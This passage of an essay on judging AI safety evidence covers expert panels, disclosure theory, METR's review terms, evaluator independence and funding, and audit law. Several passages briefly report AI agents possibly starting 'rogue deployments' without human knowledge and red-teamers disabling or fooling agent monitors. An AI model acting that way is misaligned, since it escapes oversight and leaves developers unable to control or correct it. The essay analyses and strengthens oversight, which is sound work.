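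Noticing that evidence is weak doesn't guarantee a better verdict. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* reports that mock jurors could tell stronger expert testimony from weaker, but their verdicts did not consistently reflect the difference. *The Impact of Rape Myth Education on Jury Decision-Making*, a review of mock-jury research, cites evidence that jurors continue to use their own judgement rather than simply obeying experts. It also discusses an experiment in which cross-examination reversed the effect of an expert's testimony, though critics objected that the questioning went further than a real court would allow.

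Cross-examination can therefore expose a weak study, but it may also damage a sound one, depending largely on whether the questioner understands the subject. *Litigation-Generated Science* argues that lawyers with their own expert advisers can expose poor research, perhaps better than peer review does. In a hearing about Anthropic's survey, a well-briefed lawyer could ask whether "unlikely" covered a 40% chance, and the jury would understand both the question and the answer.

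### Who should judge

Organisers should consider more than credentials when choosing judges. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, each judge in the more accurate half was right in at least 90% of their debates between humans. Organisers could give candidates practice disputes with known answers, and choose those who do well and whose confidence matches their accuracy. They should also look for people with different starting assumptions, because the choice of judges could otherwise decide the verdict on a question like AI catastrophe.

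Several judges are better than one only if each is more often right than wrong. If seven judges each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 71% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority will be right about 39% of the time. A panel that doesn't understand the evidence can therefore do worse than a single member deciding alone.

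Judges should record their verdicts before they talk to each other. Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into majority votes and found that debate raised the groups' accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussion after the debate didn't help the groups that tried it, whose accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. This seems to conflict with the jury research, though the mock jurors who benefited from discussion had a specific flaw to talk about.

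Requiring judges to agree may make their decisions less accurate. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three identical AI judges to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without that requirement, judges who alone held the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, compared with 18% for those who alone held the wrong one. People may behave differently, but there is little downside to letting panel members disagree.

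Judges should also be free to give no verdict. When Khan and colleagues discarded every verdict in which the judge was less than 75% confident, 65% of the verdicts remained, and 94% of those were right. A finding of "we can't tell" is useful if it stops a developer from presenting an undecided question as settled in its favor.

### What a neutral expert can add

A court or committee can appoint an expert who works for neither side, as an American judge did in the litigation over breast implants. This helps most when the parties' experts disagree about something a competent third person could check. But judges who rely on one neutral expert find it hard to notice when that expert is wrong, so both parties should be able to question the expert in front of the judges.

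A neutral expert could also guarantee that quotations are genuine, as the software did in the story experiments. Suppose a critic has seen the secret transcripts of Model X and says that one attempt stopped because the simulated network crashed. The expert could confirm that the transcript shows this and that the next page doesn't contradict it. The judges could then decide whether the attempt should count. Checking the transcript is a narrower job than deciding whether the model is safe, so more people are qualified to do it, and both sides are more likely to accept the result.

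### Publishing a dissent

If a panel publishes only its majority verdict, readers can't tell a close decision from a unanimous one. They learn more if each judge gives a probability, the main reason for it and what would change it. For Model X, a panel might write, "Two of us are over 90% confident that the model completes fewer than 5% of attempts. The third is 60% confident, because several attempts ended when the network crashed. She would agree with the other two after 20 more attempts without a crash."

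The developer then knows what to test next, and outsiders can see whether the result supports the dissent. The panel should also publish the votes its judges cast before their discussion. If a judge changed sides, readers can ask whether an argument persuaded them or they gave in to the others' impatience.

### What a lay reader can use

Readers who can't follow the technical argument can still ask how strong the evidence is on each side. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends asking experts to rate separately the evidence that a risk will occur and the evidence that it won't. One expert might answer 0.2 and 0.3, leaving 0.5 unassigned. Another might answer 0.4 and 0.6, leaving nothing unassigned. If both had just given a probability of 40%, readers would not have known that the first expert was largely guessing.

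A track record is useful if it includes all of someone's predictions, with dates and probabilities, and if there are enough of them. Three correct predictions out of three are weak evidence of skill, because coin tosses would do as well one time in eight. The predictions should also resemble the present question. Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting events months or a few years ahead, so their record is weaker evidence about the year 2100. Readers can also check what happened to a developer's earlier claims. OpenAI's overcount of its First Proof solutions was a small error, and correcting it within a week counts in the company's favour.

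Readers can also look for concessions against interest, which are statements the speaker had a reason not to make. Suppose a developer would write "our tests rule this danger out" 90% of the time when the tests do rule it out and 50% of the time when they don't. The statement then multiplies the odds that it is true by 1.8. Suppose the developer would write "our tests can't rule this danger out" 60% of the time when that is true and 2% of the time when it isn't. That statement multiplies the odds by 30. Critics make concessions too. METR's agreement that the risk from automated R&D was very low is stronger evidence because METR had just found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

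An admission is better evidence if it weakens the speaker's position on the question in dispute, but some apparent concessions do the speaker no harm. A company that says its model is dangerously good at hacking is also telling customers that the model is powerful, and a company that admits several minor faults may be hoping that readers will trust it about a major one. OpenAI's statement that it could have acted sooner on the warnings before the Hugging Face attack is better evidence, because critics could use it against the company.

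## Keeping reviewers independent and making findings count

A company's admissions are useful evidence, but a company with bad news can also say nothing. Economists have worked out what outsiders should conclude from silence, and their theory helps show which review terms let a company hide a bad result.

### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller may reveal a product's quality even if no law requires it. This happens if the seller can prove the quality at no cost, buyers know the seller has the proof, and buyers draw sensible conclusions when the seller withholds it.

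Suppose AI developers' safety is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it.

1. If nobody published a score, outsiders would assume that every developer was average, at 50. Every developer above 50 would then gain by publishing.
2. Once they had published, the silent developers would range from 0 to 50, with an average of 25. Those between 25 and 50 would then gain by publishing too.
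3. The average of the rest would fall to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on. In the end everyone above 0 publishes, and outsiders take silence to mean a score of 0.

The argument fails if outsiders can't tell whether the evidence exists, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose that only 75 of 100 developers have had a safety review, and outsiders don't know which. The other 25 have nothing to publish and would score 50 on average. Reviewed developers now publish only if they score above 33⅓. The 25 that score lower stay silent, and their average is 16⅔. Outsiders can't tell the two silent groups apart, so they judge all 50 developers by their combined average of 33⅓. A reviewed developer with a lower score therefore does better by staying silent. For example, outsiders would rate a silent developer that scored 5 at about 33.

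If a share p of developers has had a review, the cut-off is

100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

Even if 99% of developers have had a review, the cut-off is about 9, so a little doubt about whether evidence exists is enough to protect the worst developers.

Some developers will also stay silent if disclosure harms them. If publishing gives away trade secrets worth 10 points to a developer, everyone below 20 stays silent. Outsiders may also not be suspicious enough of silence. In the laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that people often failed to treat silence as a bad sign, and those with bad news took advantage of this.

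### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 shows how these conditions can fail. METR examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it.

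Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and private information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report on these terms:

- No company could veto the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.
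- A company could leave without any public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information.
- A company could redact or anonymise its own information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

The second term recreates Dye's problem. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end but not whether another took part and left, so a company's absence from the report is hardly evidence against it. The right to leave also gave the four that stayed some bargaining power over what METR wrote about them.

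METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. This is a reasonable editorial rule, but METR describes no equivalent for flattering claims. If it applied the rule only to criticism, the report would be biased even if every sentence were true. Without comparisons, readers can only assume that each company is about as safe as the group, which favours the least safe of the four.

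METR defends these terms as an improvement, because companies had previously been able to approve or block some of its evaluation reports. It describes the project as a pilot that it did not design to provide robust accountability, and it stands by its conclusions. It also wants later assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the access let METR put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

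The published findings support part of this defence, since none of the companies could have wanted a report that its own agents might go rogue. Four companies might also have refused a stricter agreement. But METR could easily remove the right to leave silently next time by announcing the participants when a review begins, so that readers would notice if one was missing from the report. Leading medical journals adopted a similar rule in 2005, when they began refusing clinical trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients.

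METR's later work at Anthropic had better terms in this respect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in its first paragraph that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and it includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists and who is withholding it.

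They still can't infer that the evidence is bad for Anthropic, because the company may have another reason to withhold it. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who responded to the report, argued in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced that explaining what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. This reason is plausible, and it would apply whether the evidence was reassuring or alarming.

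### Who pays and who chooses

A reviewer's independence depends on who pays, who picks the reviewer and who can withdraw access. The main arrangements divide these powers differently.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit with free access | Donors, though developers supply free use of their models | The developer and the evaluator, by agreement | The developer can refuse access next time |
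| Paid consultant | The developer | The developer | The evaluator wants to keep a customer |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The government | It may depend on voluntary access, and ministers can change its priorities |
| Licensed auditor | Usually the developer | The developer, from an approved list | Auditors may compete by being lenient |

The best evidence on payment comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their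 factories went on to pollute less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of who paid. Repeating an AI evaluation is also harder than repeating a chimney reading.

A central fund would be simple to set up for AI, but random assignment needs enough qualified evaluators to choose from. The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers of the DeepMind safety case, told NPR that people with the expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

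In August, METR reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, which is a lot for a nonprofit. Yet its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. More funding would therefore not quickly produce more reviewers, especially since AI companies can hire the same people.

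METR has also become stricter about donations. Barnes wrote in an earlier post that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, other than senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It receives money from Britain's AI Security Institute and a small amount from the European Commission's AI Office for technical assistance.

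METR still depends on the companies for access. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with developers. The other three concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba that anyone can download. NPR also quotes a disclosure in which METR said that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with such staff. Disclosure doesn't remove these conflicts, but it lets readers look harder at the judgements the conflicts could have affected.

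### Time and permission

Developers also decide how long a test can last. The evaluation nonprofit SecureBio agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release, but received four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit the time available. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, warns that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

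Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that accepts a four-day test lets the developer mention an independent evaluation in its system card, but the public gets no outside test if the evaluator refuses. SecureBio accepted and published how much time it had, which at least lets readers discount the result.

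Evaluators can have the least freedom to publish when their findings could still change a developer's decision to release a model. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that outside evaluators of GPT-5 could publish without OpenAI's approval if they had tested the released model independently. They needed approval to publish tests done before release because a confidentiality agreement covered that work.

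Government institutes avoid some of these problems because they don't need a developer's money. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a mission to inform governments. Since November 2023, the institute has built one of the world's largest teams of this kind. But British law doesn't require developers to give the institute access before a release. A government may also want AI companies to invest in the country, which gives it a conflict of interest.

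### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do something similar. Working inside a company changes what evaluators can see, but they can still be nonprofits or paid consultants with the usual conflicts of interest.

In mid-September, Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Accenture already had a separate business relationship promoting Anthropic's AI tools to other businesses, and NPR reported that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among the qualities an evaluator needs, including that it should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets this test depends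 on how much it earns from the relationship, and Anthropic could settle the question by publishing that figure.

On 15 October Anthropic announced access for the six METR employees. Its scheme has three levels, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026):

- Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
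- Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval.
- Those at the top also have access much like an employee's. METR was the only one there in October.

Anthropic's staff can talk to METR as they would to a colleague working on misalignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

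METR's November assessment did not test the October terms. McCandlish wrote that the work had begun well before the embedding and was separate from it, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Under the October terms, wanting to avoid helping competitors would not clearly justify a redaction unless the information also concerned architecture or another agreed category. The embedded team's first report will show how narrow those categories are in practice.

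Anthropic compares the scheme with bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could presumably end it. Bank examiners haven't always stayed independent, either. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor who reviewed supervision by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that its staff were often too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this risk but would lose some of the knowledge that makes embedding useful.

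OpenAI has so far given outside reviewers access for shorter projects. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research reported on three weeks they had spent trying to defeat its system for monitoring internal agents. According to METR, they found several new vulnerabilities. A METR researcher had done the same at Anthropic in March, disabling or fooling the monitors with modest effort. However, METR thought the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so evading them would be much harder for a current model whose reasoning they can read.

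### Whether findings change decisions

An independent evaluator with good access can still have no effect if the developer ignores its findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026, is the largest attempt to measure whether evaluations have an effect. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and sorted the findings.

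| Category | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Of those 211, findings that met set criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings with no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented publicly | 154 |
| Of the 211, findings that policymakers had taken up | 40 |
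| Of those 40, cases that involved binding action | 1 |

Casper and colleagues judged hazards by the companies' own safety frameworks. They counted a company as responding only if it took a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and publicly linked that step to the finding. By this standard, companies responded to 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14%.

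The true share of findings that led to a fix is probably higher, because a company might fix a problem without crediting the evaluator or before the evaluator publishes. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the true share would be 57%, but the study's figure would still be 14%. That figure measures what the public can verify, and Casper and colleagues limit their conclusion to that.

Disclosure theory can help interpret the other 154. A company that has fixed a dangerous flaw usually gains by announcing it, so silence is some evidence that it hasn't. But by announcing a fix, the company also admits that the flaw existed, which a lawyer could use in a lawsuit, and it may show attackers where to look in older versions. For these reasons, some companies that had fixed the flaw would still stay silent.

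Some findings also lead a company to revise its reports without changing its practices. For example, METR's questions about written reasoning led Anthropic to correct its 2025 report. Such a correction is useful, but it adds no safeguard and would not count as a response in the Belfer Center's sense.

### When the standard moves

A company can also more easily ignore a finding that it breached a standard if it can change that standard. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that a third-party review found in July 2026 that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. A company can have good reasons to change a protocol, since some early commitments were probably unworkable. Changing it quietly is harder to defend, because outsiders then have to compare the old and new versions to find out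 what was removed.

Companies can also write exceptions into their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to disclose any such adjustment publicly. The clause protects OpenAI from falling behind a reckless competitor, but it also means that one company's carelessness can lower safety standards at another.

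METR's November findings tested one of Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then, Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps to monitor its own AI development and make its models harder to steal. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) Anthropic's August risk report put its models below the threshold.

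NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for the speedup and attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

Whether this crosses the threshold depends on whether the calculation counts the whole increase in pace or only AI's share. If the overall pace has doubled, Anthropic is making two years of progress in one. But if AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times, which is slightly too low. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not claim to speak for the report's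 team.

McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis, including how the company measured up to its policy. That analysis matters more than another general statement of agreement. If Anthropic accepts that it has crossed the threshold, outsiders can ask whether it has taken the steps it planned. If Anthropic disagrees, it has to explain which calculation it used and whether it chose that calculation before seeing the result.

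### Audit duties and powers to act

In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. She wants measurement standards, ways to tell the relevant outsiders about failed checks, clear responsibilities and a duty to fix what evaluators find. Most of the American measures cover only some of these.

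On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". If a company broke this public pledge, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against it for deceiving consumers. Deception would be hard to prove, however, because a company could satisfy the wording by hiring a lenient evaluator for a narrow task.

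NPR reported soon afterwards that no law required third-party evaluations. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of large developers, so that will no longer be true once the audit duty takes effect. California's legislature had removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in the US House of Representatives, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI supports it.

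California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers' safety. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have helped a developer defend itself in a lawsuit over harm. This would have given developers a reason to seek review, but also to look for the easiest certifier. Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued complex securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the top ratings proved badly wrong. The state would therefore have needed to audit the certifiers.

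AB 1405, also from 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors, set rules for their conduct, and provide a way to report misconduct. It would not require developers to hire an auditor, but combined with an audit mandate, it could make it harder for a developer to choose a reviewer with an undisclosed interest in the result.

The European Union has the strongest powers of these. Its AI Act encourages, but does not strictly require, developers of the most powerful models to use outside evaluators. The European Commission can also demand documents and access to a model, and can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual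 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

These powers help only if the Commission has enough experts to decide when to use them, and it is recruiting from the same small field as everyone else. A fine is also a poor response to a hazard that needs fixing within days.

Elsewhere, even getting the evidence can depend on the company's consent. A committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's November report, and Anthropic refused, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. On 4 December the committee's chair, Byrne, asked again for a confidential copy by 11 December (*METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's concern about competitors doesn't explain why a committee bound to secrecy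 couldn't read the material. Commons committees can formally demand documents, but they have little practical power to punish a refusal.

A legislature could make findings harder to ignore without letting a regulator stop a release. In the United States, the Department of Transportation has to respond within 90 days to safety recommendations from the NTSB, which investigates air accidents. The department may reject a recommendation, but it has to give reasons, and the NTSB publishes whether it finds the response acceptable. A legislature could require AI developers to respond to reviewers' findings in a similar way, but with a shorter deadline, because a model may be obsolete in 90 days.

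Suppose an auditor reports that Model X completed three of ten attacks on the simulated network. The developer would have 30 days to publish a fix, a rebuttal or its reasons for accepting the risk. If it announced a fix, the auditor would repeat the test. The auditor would need 59 attempts without a completed attack, as the developer did, because after only ten the true rate could still be as high as 26%. The law would have to guarantee the auditor enough time and access to run all 59.
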